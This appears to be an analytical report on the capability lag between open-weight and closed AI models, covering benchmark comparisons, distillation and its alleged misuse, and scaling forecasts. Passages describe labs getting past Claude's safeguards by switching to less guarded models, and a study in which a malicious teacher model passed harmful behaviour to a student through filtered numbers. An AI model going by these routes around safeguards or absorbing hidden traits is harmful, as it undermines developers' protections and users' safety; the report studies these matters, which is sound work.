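The choice of index mattered even more in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Many people in Washington and Silicon Valley had assumed that China was six to twelve months behind. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) presented Kimi K3 as a sign that this lead might have collapsed, but Moonshot AI's own *Kimi K3* acknowledged that the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

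Kimi K3's results ranged from first place to a heavy defeat:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed result |
|---|---|---|
| Code Arena: Frontend (users vote on web pages) | 1,679 | 1,631 |
| AA-Briefcase (long office tasks) | 1,543 | 1,574 |
| Intelligence Index | 57 | 60 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | about 39% | close to 90% |

The web-page and mathematics results come from The Decoder, and the office-work and index scores for Kimi K3 from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). Kimi K3's 48-point lead on web pages implies that users would prefer its page to Claude Fable 5's about 57% of the time. On the mathematics test, the best closed models had about 14 times Kimi K3's odds of solving a problem.

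In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated Kimi K3's lag on two indexes. On the Intelligence Index, Kimi K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. On the Epoch index, it scored between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The Epoch calculation used a preliminary score of 155.5, which scaling01 computed from early results published by Epoch AI and Moonshot.

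These lags differ because the indexes emphasize different skills. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Intelligence Index. Open-weight models have gained most in these skills, as Dborin's coding results also show. The Epoch index gives more weight to benchmarks that separate strong models from weak ones, and it includes FrontierMath, where Kimi K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Kimi K3 did better on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, beating Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. However, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agents, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics benchmark among them.

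Later judgements of Kimi K3 were closer to the Epoch figure. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four months behind and guessed six. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap on the Epoch index at 5 points on 1 September, or about four months at the frontier's recent pace. Mozilla also fitted its own trend to METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete, and estimated that open-weight models trail by 4.4 months. At that lag, closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the lag.

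So Kimi K3 narrowed the lag somewhat, and Axios's talk of collapse was premature. Epoch AI's strict average for early 2026 was six months, and by a similar standard Kimi K3 was about five months behind. The eight months that Axios took as its starting point came from CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI had used other tests, so it is not possible to subtract one figure from the other. (In a joint evaluation of Kimi K3's hacking ability, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the agencies found it well below the leading closed models but gave no general lag.)

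Not everyone who can download a model can run it. Kimi K3 is almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4 and needs far more memory than a home computer has. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the leader on the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on one graphics card scores 23 below. A study from August 2025, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. The lag is therefore longer for someone working alone at home than for a company or government that can rent servers.

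### Public tests and private tests

Developers can train for a public test, on purpose or by accident, but this is much harder when the questions are secret. Ihle (2026), in *How far behind are open models*, compared results on nine public and eight private benchmarks to check whether the public ones make open-weight models look more capable than they are. In late May 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on the private ones.

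Ihle divides each benchmark into thresholds, usually at every 5%, and measures the time from the day a closed model first crosses a threshold to the day an open-weight model does. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first model to cross several thresholds. DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of them on 20 January 2025, so each of those has a lag of 4.3 months. Ihle assigns each lag to the date the open-weight model caught up, in this case January 2025, so thresholds that no open-weight model has crossed yet do not distort his recent figures. If an open-weight model catches up with the same closed model at several thresholds on one benchmark, he counts the pair only once for that benchmark. This leaves about 110 data points.

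Ihle found that these lags were shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and then grew. The pattern appeared on both public and private benchmarks, which have no tests in common, and it held when he counted only Chinese open-weight models. His data stop before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so they can't show whether the lags kept growing into the second half of 2026.

He measures the lag from when a closed model first reaches a level, while Epoch AI measures it from when the frontier moves past that level, so his method gives longer lags. His 8 to 10 months are therefore not directly comparable with Epoch AI's four. But he used the same starting point for public and private tests, so it can't have caused the difference between the two kinds of test.

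Some of the data have other problems, most of which Ihle points out himself:

- Few benchmarks have tested every model. For each threshold, someone had to judge whether a missing model would probably have crossed it first. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and Ihle overruled some of them, always to let a data point in.
- The first model past a threshold has often had a lucky run. Most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to be lucky, which lengthens the lag.
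- Some of the private tests are only partly private. OpenAI has had access to some of FrontierMath, and the ARC Prize Foundation has to send its semi-private questions through developers' services to test closed models. Either could have inflated closed models' scores and therefore the private lag.
- Many of the public scores from 2023 and 2024 came from the developers themselves.

Several of these problems would make the private lag too long, but none looks large enough on its own to explain four extra months.

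### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight

Evaluations of a single model show the same contrast. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in late April 2026 and reported that it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI ran its own tests and found the model about as capable as GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
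|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software, public) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
| Overall, Elo-type scale | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

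DeepSeek's claim that V4 Pro is level with Claude Opus 4.6 holds in the top three rows, where V4 Pro scores higher on two tests and comes within 5 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified. But V4 Pro trails by 16 and 17 percentage points respectively on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, which DeepSeek left out of its report. DeepSeek and CAISI may both have reported accurate numbers and simply tested different things.

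GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points overall, which means its odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high. Within the margins of error on both scores, that ratio ranges from 11 to 18. Claude Opus 4.6's odds are about three times V4 Pro's.

These odds apply to a single task, and the totals in the table give much smaller ratios. On PortBench, GPT-5.5 scores 78% and V4 Pro scores 44%, an odds ratio of only 4.5. One reason is that some tasks are too easy or too hard to tell two models apart. Suppose both models solve the same third of a test's tasks and both fail another third. On the remaining third, the weaker model succeeds half the time and the stronger one, with 14 times the odds, succeeds 93% of the time. Their totals are then 50% and 64%, an odds ratio of only 1.8.

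CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) did the same for an open-weight model from June. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 in coding, which would put it at most two months behind. CAISI found it comparable overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated a lag of 3.4 months for the same model on the Intelligence Index. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on SWE-bench Verified, against GPT-5.5's 81%, but 42% on PortBench, against GPT-5.5's 78%.

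CAISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones fell from eight months in April to six in June. CAISI changed its tests in between, so the drop is not clear evidence that open-weight models are catching up. The later evaluation left out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points. On PortBench, which CAISI used both times, GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro.

An earlier evaluation also found that open-weight models did best on knowledge and mathematics. In CAISI (2025), Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same as GPT-5 on a broad test of knowledge (89% against 90%) and slightly higher on a mathematics contest. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 56%, behind GPT-5 at 63% and Claude Opus 4, then about six months old, at 67%.

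### What could explain the difference

The usual suspicion is that open-weight developers tune their models to public tests, by failing to remove test questions from the training data or by training on tasks built to resemble the test. Ihle suspects both. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, presumes that the leading Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than American labs do, because they want to be seen as always just behind the frontier. He adds that it would be naive to attribute their success to overfitting, since the models are strong.

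The two software tests in CAISI's table may not support this suspicion, even though V4 Pro nearly keeps up with GPT-5.5 on the public one, SWE-bench Verified, and falls far behind on the secret one, PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed American model, scores within 1 percentage point of V4 Pro on SWE-bench Verified and within 3 on PortBench. OpenAI may also tune its small models to public tests, but the simpler explanation is that PortBench separates strong models from weaker ones more sharply, whoever made them. CAISI's hacking benchmark also fits this explanation, because it is public and GPT-5.5 still scored more than twice as high as V4 Pro.

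Ihle's result is better evidence of tuning because he compared dates instead of scores. If a test separates models more sharply, the score gap between two models grows, but the date when the frontier passed the weaker model's score stays the same. So a difference in sharpness can't explain why the lag is about four months longer on private tests.

The difference in subject between Ihle's public and private benchmarks might explain part of this. The public ones are mostly school and contest mathematics, exam questions and coding, while the private ones include research-level mathematics, abstract puzzles, trick questions and unusual machine-learning tasks. Open-weight models may simply be worse at unfamiliar problems, even if nobody trained them specifically for the public tests. Kimi K3's results fit this explanation fairly well. On AA-Briefcase, which is fully private, it came within 31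 points of the leader, Claude Fable 5, which would therefore win only about 54% of direct comparisons. Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 for that kind of work, although the questions were secret. On FrontierMath, which is also private, Kimi K3 was far behind. Open-weight models trail by six to seven months on two specialised tests from Epoch AI, its cybersecurity index and a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

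It may not matter much whether the cause is tuning or a narrower range of skills to someone who wants to know what a model can do in practice, because either way a score on familiar tasks overstates how well the model will do on unfamiliar ones. Cloutier and colleagues noticed this in their own office, where they preferred Claude Fable 5 for daily work even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their composite. They preferred Fable partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it.

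A more mundane possibility is that poor hosting lowers Chinese models' scores, particularly on private tests. Owners of these tests don't want to send their questions to Chinese developers, so evaluators often run the models through other companies that promise to keep no data. Ihle does this for his own benchmark, WeirdML, and says that METR and Epoch AI do the same for some of theirs. These companies may run the models with small faults that nobody notices. CAISI avoided this problem by downloading the weights and running the models on servers it controlled. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a science benchmark, and a mathematics score as well for GLM-5.2. It still found lags of eight and six months, so poor hosting can't be the main cause there. However, reproducing scores on short questions doesn't entirely rule out faults that affect long agent tasks.

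CAISI also gave every model the same budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, which may cut off a model that needs more steps. Artificial Analysis (2026) puts the average cost of a task on its index at $0.04 for V4 Pro and $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a user with a fixed amount of money could let V4 Pro work much longer or try many more times. CAISI's estimate of eight months may therefore overstate the lag for such a user, though CAISI does not report how often models ran out of tokens.

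The remaining objection is that outsiders have to trust CAISI. It belongs to a government that wants American companies to lead, and outsiders can't inspect or rerun the tasks in PortBench, CAISI's own test. CAISI promised an in-depth description in May 2026, but its July report contained only a short paragraph on the test. CAISI did commit to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad, but that does not show that the tasks are sound.

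Some of the evidence does not depend on PortBench. A commenter on Ihle's study compared CAISI's scores on ARC-AGI-2 with the official ones from the ARC Prize Foundation, the private organisation that owns the test. CAISI gave GPT-5.5 79% and Claude Opus 4.6 63%, while the foundation gave them 85% and about 69%. CAISI averages the results differently, and its method did not inflate the American models' scores. Cloutier and colleagues, using different tests, also found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 after six months. A lag of six months or more for the models of early 2026 is therefore credible without PortBench. Publishing PortBench would settle the doubts about it but would also let developers train on its tasks, so it would be better for an evaluator outside the US government to run it confidentially.

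## Distillation and the other ways of catching up

Developers of open-weight models have stayed within months of the frontier with far less computing power than the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A developer with less computing power can train on a stronger model's outputs (distillation), copy leading labs' ideas, or find better methods of its own. Distillation probably helps followers most, but it saves too little computing to explain on its own how they keep up.

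### Three ways to learn from a stronger model

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then picks one. In the form of distillation that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, a "student" model learns to match all of a "teacher" model's probabilities. For text, the loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, is

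KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w) ln[p(w)/q(w)]

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose only three tokens are possible. The teacher gives them 60%, 30% and 10%, and the student gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. The loss is then 0.088, and it would be zero if the student matched the teacher exactly.

Most of what people now call distillation is simpler. A developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves its written answers, and fine-tunes the student to predict them. The loss for each token is −ln q(w), where w is the token the teacher wrote. In the example, the loss is 0.92 if the teacher wrote the first token and 1.61 if it wrote the third. Averaged over many samples, this loss equals KL(p ‖ q) plus a constant that doesn't depend on the student. Training on written text therefore pushes the student toward the same distribution as training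 on the full probabilities, but it takes more data, because each token is only one draw from the teacher's distribution. The answers are much more useful if they include the teacher's reasoning, since the student can then learn the steps as well as the result.

The teacher can also grade the student's work. The student attempts a task several times, the teacher scores each attempt, and reinforcement learning makes the better attempts more likely. A simple version of the loss is −A ln q(attempt), where A is the attempt's score minus the average score for that task. If three attempts score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, training makes the first more likely and the third less likely, while the second adds nothing to the loss because its score equals the average.

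A rival's paid service does not allow all of this:

| Method | What the teacher must supply | What a closed model's service offers |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | A probability for every possible next token | Not available |
| Fine-tuning on text | Written answers, ideally with reasoning | Answers, but usually not the full reasoning |
| Grading | Scores for the student's attempts | Available |

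Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the services don't expose the information needed to match probabilities. They sell text and grades, but their terms have long forbidden customers from using these to build competing models. Companies rarely enforced that rule. American academics and makers of small open models worried about it in 2022 and 2023, but Lambert knows of no action against any of them. With an open-weight teacher, all three methods are technically possible, because anyone who runs the model can read its probabilities.

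### How much distillation transfers

DeepSeek provided an early measurement in January 2025, when it fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on text from its reasoning model R1. The scores themselves are now history, because the leading models of 2026 do far better than R1 on GPQA, a set of science questions. The comparison between teacher and students is still useful:

| Model | Active weights | AIME (contest mathematics) | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
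|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept most of R1's ability on these tests, although it is much smaller than R1, which has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for any one token. The smallest student kept much less, and its 33.8% on GPQA is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The MATH scores make the transfer look better than it was, because R1 was close to the maximum score. The 32B student trails R1 by only 3 percentage points on MATH, but R1's odds of a right answer are 2.2 times the student's. On GPQA, the student trails by 9 points, but R1's odds are only 1.5 times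 as high.

The estimated saving for these students also depends on the test. Epoch AI calculates that distillation let them reach their GPQA scores with several times less computing for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. For their MATH scores, the saving was a factor of a hundred or more. A developer that wants a generally capable model should expect a saving closer to the GPQA figure. The fully open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. OpenAI's mini models also hint at how much distillation can save. They may have several times fewer weights than the models they learned from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do noticeably worse, however, on tests that depend on recalling facts.

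From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute a developer needs by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten. If the reduction were threefold, a tenfold compute shortage would in effect shrink to about 3.3-fold. Distillation also takes surprisingly little data. Epoch AI estimates that the text needed to distil R1 is around 4 billion tokens, compared with the trillions that developers use in pretraining.

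### The allegations against Chinese labs

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese labs of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The labs mainly wanted to copy Claude's skill at coding, using tools and working as an agent. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers to produce scores for reinforcement learning.

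Lambert estimated how useful this data was by assuming that each exchange ran to between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens, which would give Moonshot and MiniMax 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. Olmo 3, which Lambert helped to build, used 20 billion tokens of such text, so he thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. He dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as too few to matter for its next big model. But at the same length per exchange, they would total 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, close to what Epoch AI thinks is enough to distil R1. Even a small collection could teach a model one new skill.

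None of the three labs had publicly responded when TechInformed reported the accusation. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes much of the online reaction as hostile to Anthropic. Critics pointed to the $1.5 billion Anthropic had paid to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement may affect how much sympathy the company deserves, but it has no bearing on whether distillation works.

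By the summer the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, named seven Chinese developers and gave totals for five of them:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
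| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Not all of these exchanges became training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. It did this almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the results for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges in one June campaign to clean up text it had already collected. The attributions rest mostly on Anthropic's own records, so outsiders have to take them on trust. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it supports export controls on chips and argued in February that the Chinese labs' fast progress depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models.

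In September, the NSA, the FBI and the American government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published an advisory about the campaigns, which added StepFun to the list of accused companies. The advisory called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop.

### Did Claude Fable teach Kimi K3?

Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that came within about five months of the frontier in July 2026, is the most disputed case. On 22 July, a week after its release, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to build it. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also accused the company of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. But Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes him defending "legitimate" distillation, which developers use to make smaller and more efficient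 models.

Moonshot had already denied that Kimi K3 was a copy of existing models. The day before the accusation, Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, told reporters that the improvement came from the model's original architecture, the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily* reported. According to the same article, Dean Ball, who leads strategic futures work at OpenAI and is a harsh critic of Kimi K3, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance. Another Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, because Fable became public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) includes that reply and researchers' objections that officials had given no evidence and that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output.

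Xian's figure of 15 days is probably too low, because Artificial Analysis published scores for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before Kimi K3 came out. Five weeks is still too short to train a model with 2.8 trillion weights from scratch, but it might be long enough to add some of Fable's answers late in post-training. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable probably had no effect on Kimi K3, given the timing.

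Anthropic's own account does not support Kratsios on this point either. Its September report says that Moonshot's campaign targeted the older Opus models, and that the only distillation case involving Fable was a failed attempt by Z.ai. It also dates Moonshot's 23 million exchanges to between May and July, when the company was probably finishing Kimi K3. If Anthropic's records are right, Moonshot may well have used Claude's outputs to help train Kimi K3, but those outputs almost certainly came from Opus.

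On 27 July, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations lacked any actual evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). At least one American company, the startup Thinking Machines, has done so, using Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune (2026). Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, however, so Thinking Machines did not need fraudulent accounts to use it.

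### What reinforcement learning adds

Lambert and Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, both think people overrate distillation. Millidge argues that a teacher's text mostly gives a student model a start, and that the larger gains come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on tasks where a program, rather than a teacher, grades the attempts. The attempts have to be the student's own, because a teacher's solutions show what a different model would do and so correct fewer of the student's mistakes.

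DeepSeek supplied the best evidence for this in January 2025. Alongside R1, it trained a version using only reinforcement learning, with no examples of reasoning to start from. This version was less efficient to train and wrote oddly, but it learned to reason. Millidge concludes that Chinese labs could manage without distilling American models. They could also pay experts to write out solutions, as American labs do through companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor. He thinks they distil because models are cheaper and less trouble than people, and Zyphra does it for the same reason.

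Lambert adds that a stronger model is not always a better teacher. Researchers who build open reasoning datasets have found it hard to replace their teachers with the newest models, and a smaller model often works best. He also doubts that grading by the strongest models adds much, because an expensive teacher would have to grade the huge number of attempts that reinforcement learning produces, and its scores would be noisy. MiniMax, however, seems to have wanted the newest teacher. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

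A weakness in Millidge's argument is that a teacher model can also help with reinforcement learning. He says the hard part is building varied tasks that are difficult to cheat on and programs that mark them reliably, and that a lab has to develop this ability for itself. But Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help build such training environments, and that Z.ai used it to write tasks and solutions. If so, losing access to Claude would also slow their reinforcement learning, though it probably wouldn't stop it, because strong open-weight models can do some of this work too.

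Epoch AI and Lambert disagree less than they seem to. Distillation can cut the computing a lab needs by several times without being the main reason for the lab's success. Epoch AI agrees with Lambert that a follower still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning. Lambert accepts that distillation can help a great deal when a lab enters a field where it has no training data, such as the research physics in the CritPt benchmark, on which American models are far ahead. The official American view that distillation is the core of Chinese strategy is harder to defend, because its supporters would have to explain how these labs got through the long stages of training for which a teacher's answers are not enough.

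### Do students miss what safeguards block?

If followers gain even part of their ability from distillation, the leaders' safeguards might limit what they learn. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as an explanation for Kimi K3's uneven results. In tests by the British and American governments, the model scored 32% on a benchmark of exploiting software flaws, against 76% for the leading American models, even though it did well on many general tests. Anthropic's classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and Claude's answers, block advanced hacking requests. A model trained on Claude's answers would therefore see plenty of ordinary programming but very little hacking.

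Z.ai's experience supports the first step of this hypothesis. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to distil Fable's hacking skills and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. Safeguards can evidently keep one model's answers from a distiller, but they protect much less if another model of similar strength will answer.

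The next step is to ask whether the missing answers explain Kimi K3's weakness. If they do, distilled models should trail by more in subjects that safeguards block than in subjects that nobody blocks. The available results don't show this:

- Mathematics is not a subject that safeguards block, yet on FrontierMath's hardest tier Kimi K3 was at least as far behind as in hacking.
- The British institute had earlier estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber ability, and The Decoder says Kimi K3's results fit that pattern. Its general lag was about five months, so there may be no extra lag to explain.
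- In CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.5 had 5.2 times the odds of solving a hacking challenge. The ratio was 4.5 for moving software between languages and 4.4 for abstract puzzles, which are both harmless.

Anthropic's experiments also count against the strong form of the hypothesis. The company found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic published no figures, and the finding supports its case for action against distillers. But the finding is somewhat more believable because it also implies that Anthropic's safeguards protect less than the company might like.

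Kimi K3's weakness at hacking could also have explanations that don't involve blocked answers. An attack on software takes many steps, so a small difference in reliability at each step has a large effect on the result. A model that completes each step 99% of the time finishes a 30-step task 74% of the time, while a model at 95% finishes it only 21% of the time. Moonshot also concentrated on coding and office work, and may have built few hacking tasks for reinforcement learning. Finally, Kimi K3's general scores look strongest on the kinds of test that Moonshot chose to publish, so any other result looks like a special weakness.

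The government testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so their comparison included skills that a distiller could not have copied through the public service. The Decoder takes this as support for the hypothesis. It shows that the answers were hard to get, but not that Kimi K3 would have done much better with them. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of the same student model on the same teacher's answers, leaving out the hacking answers for one copy, and then compare their hacking skills. On present evidence, blocked answers may explain a little of Kimi K3's weakness, and a general lag probably explains most of it.

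### Whether safety training passes to the student

Distillation cannot copy filters, monitoring or account bans, because they are not part of the teacher model's weights. It could in principle copy trained refusals, if the copied exchanges included enough of them. But a distiller mostly sends ordinary tasks, which safe and unsafe models answer the same way, and it has good reason to discard any refusals. Anthropic says Claude's safeguards do not transfer. Kimi K3's behavior is at least consistent with this, since it helped the government testers develop exploits without objecting.

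Students do pick up other habits. Some Chinese models say they are Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on text in which the phrase keeps appearing. A trait can also pass from teacher to student without appearing in the text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls about 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

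The same thing happened with a dangerous trait. The researchers used a version of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. They filtered its number lists, even removing numbers with bad associations such as 666, and trained an ordinary GPT-4.1 on the rest. The student then gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, while GPT-4.1 without this training gave none.

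A little mathematics explains how numbers can carry such a trait. Suppose student and teacher start with identical weights, and the teacher's later training changes its weights by a small amount d. Let J be the matrix that describes how a small change in the weights changes the model's outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between that direction and d is

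dᵀJᵀJd = ‖Jd‖²

which can't be negative. Whatever text the student trains on, the step never moves it against the teacher's change, and usually moves it partly the same way. That change includes the love of owls.

The argument works only if both models start from the same weights, because otherwise d and J describe different models. Consistent with this, traits in the experiments passed between copies of one model, and between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which share their starting weights, but not from GPT-4.1 nano to a Qwen model. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba train their models from their own starting weights, so subliminal learning should not pass on Claude's caution or any hidden faults it may have. The effect matters more within a company that trains new versions of a model on text from earlier ones, or among people who adapt the same open-weight model and share their data. When a student and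 teacher start from different weights, the student's safety depends on its own developer's post-training.

### Copied ideas and independent invention

A follower can also learn from a leader without using its model. Researchers talk and change jobs, and outsiders reconstruct methods from what a company publishes. Sometimes it is enough to know that something is possible. OpenAI gave few details of how its first reasoning model, o1, worked, yet DeepSeek released its own, R1, about four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, compared with perhaps 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, though the o1 figure is speculative. In an older example from biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

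Copying lets a follower skip the search for new methods, including the experiments that failed, but it does not remove the delay. A lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. The reduction in experiments also seems limited, since MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs.

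Leaders can copy methods too, and a method that doubles every lab's efficiency doesn't reduce a follower's tenfold shortage of compute. Followers also help leaders by publishing their work openly. Moonshot described one of Kimi K3's main innovations, a new way of passing information between a model's layers, in a technical report in March 2026, so rivals could read about it four months before the model came out. Closed labs publish far less, so leaders may get more from published methods than followers do, while followers get more from leaks and from knowing that something can be done. Followers probably gain more overall, but Epoch AI doubts that this comes close to making up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

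Of these routes, only independent invention could take a follower past the leader. Scarcity plausibly encourages it, because a lab with few chips has to look for efficient methods, and a lab with an enormous training run has more to lose from a failed experiment. DeepSeek's more efficient designs for attention and reinforcement learning are good examples of such invention.

The leaders have more in their favour, however. They can afford to test more ideas, and at large scale, where some methods work much better than in small trials. They also pay more. Epoch AI puts a junior researcher's salary at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google developed the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and OpenAI developed the first reasoning models. Epoch AI therefore expects that if invention favours either side, it will favour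 the leaders.

Kimi K3 is a partial counterexample. Moonshot says that changes to the architecture made it scale about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, and that a new training method lets it learn as much from 20 trillion tokens as it otherwise would from 40 trillion. If those figures are right, Moonshot's own inventions may have saved it about as much computing as distillation did. But the figures compare Kimi K3 with Moonshot's earlier methods. The leading labs also improved their methods over the same period, and they don't publish how much they gained.

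## Will the gap close, hold or widen?

The data on how far open-weight models have trailed closed ones are consistent with four forecasts. The gap may close because each extra unit of compute improves models less than the one before. The lag may hold because followers copy each advance while leaders make the next. The gap may widen because leaders have much more compute, or because their own models speed up their research.

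### The gap closes because extra compute buys less

The case for closing rests on scaling laws, equations that give a model's loss (how badly it predicts text) from the compute that went into training it. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this one:

L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, and 1.7 is the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent is small, so returns diminish fast. Halving the part of the loss above 1.7 takes almost 90 times as much compute.

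Gundlach and colleagues compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on a training run, with a leader who starts at $1,000 and multiplies the budget by 3.57 every year. Both benefit from better hardware, which gives 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make each operation 2.8 times as useful. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. These are the results:

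| Years from the start | Leader's budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 (the peak) |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 20 | $113 trillion | 0.01 |

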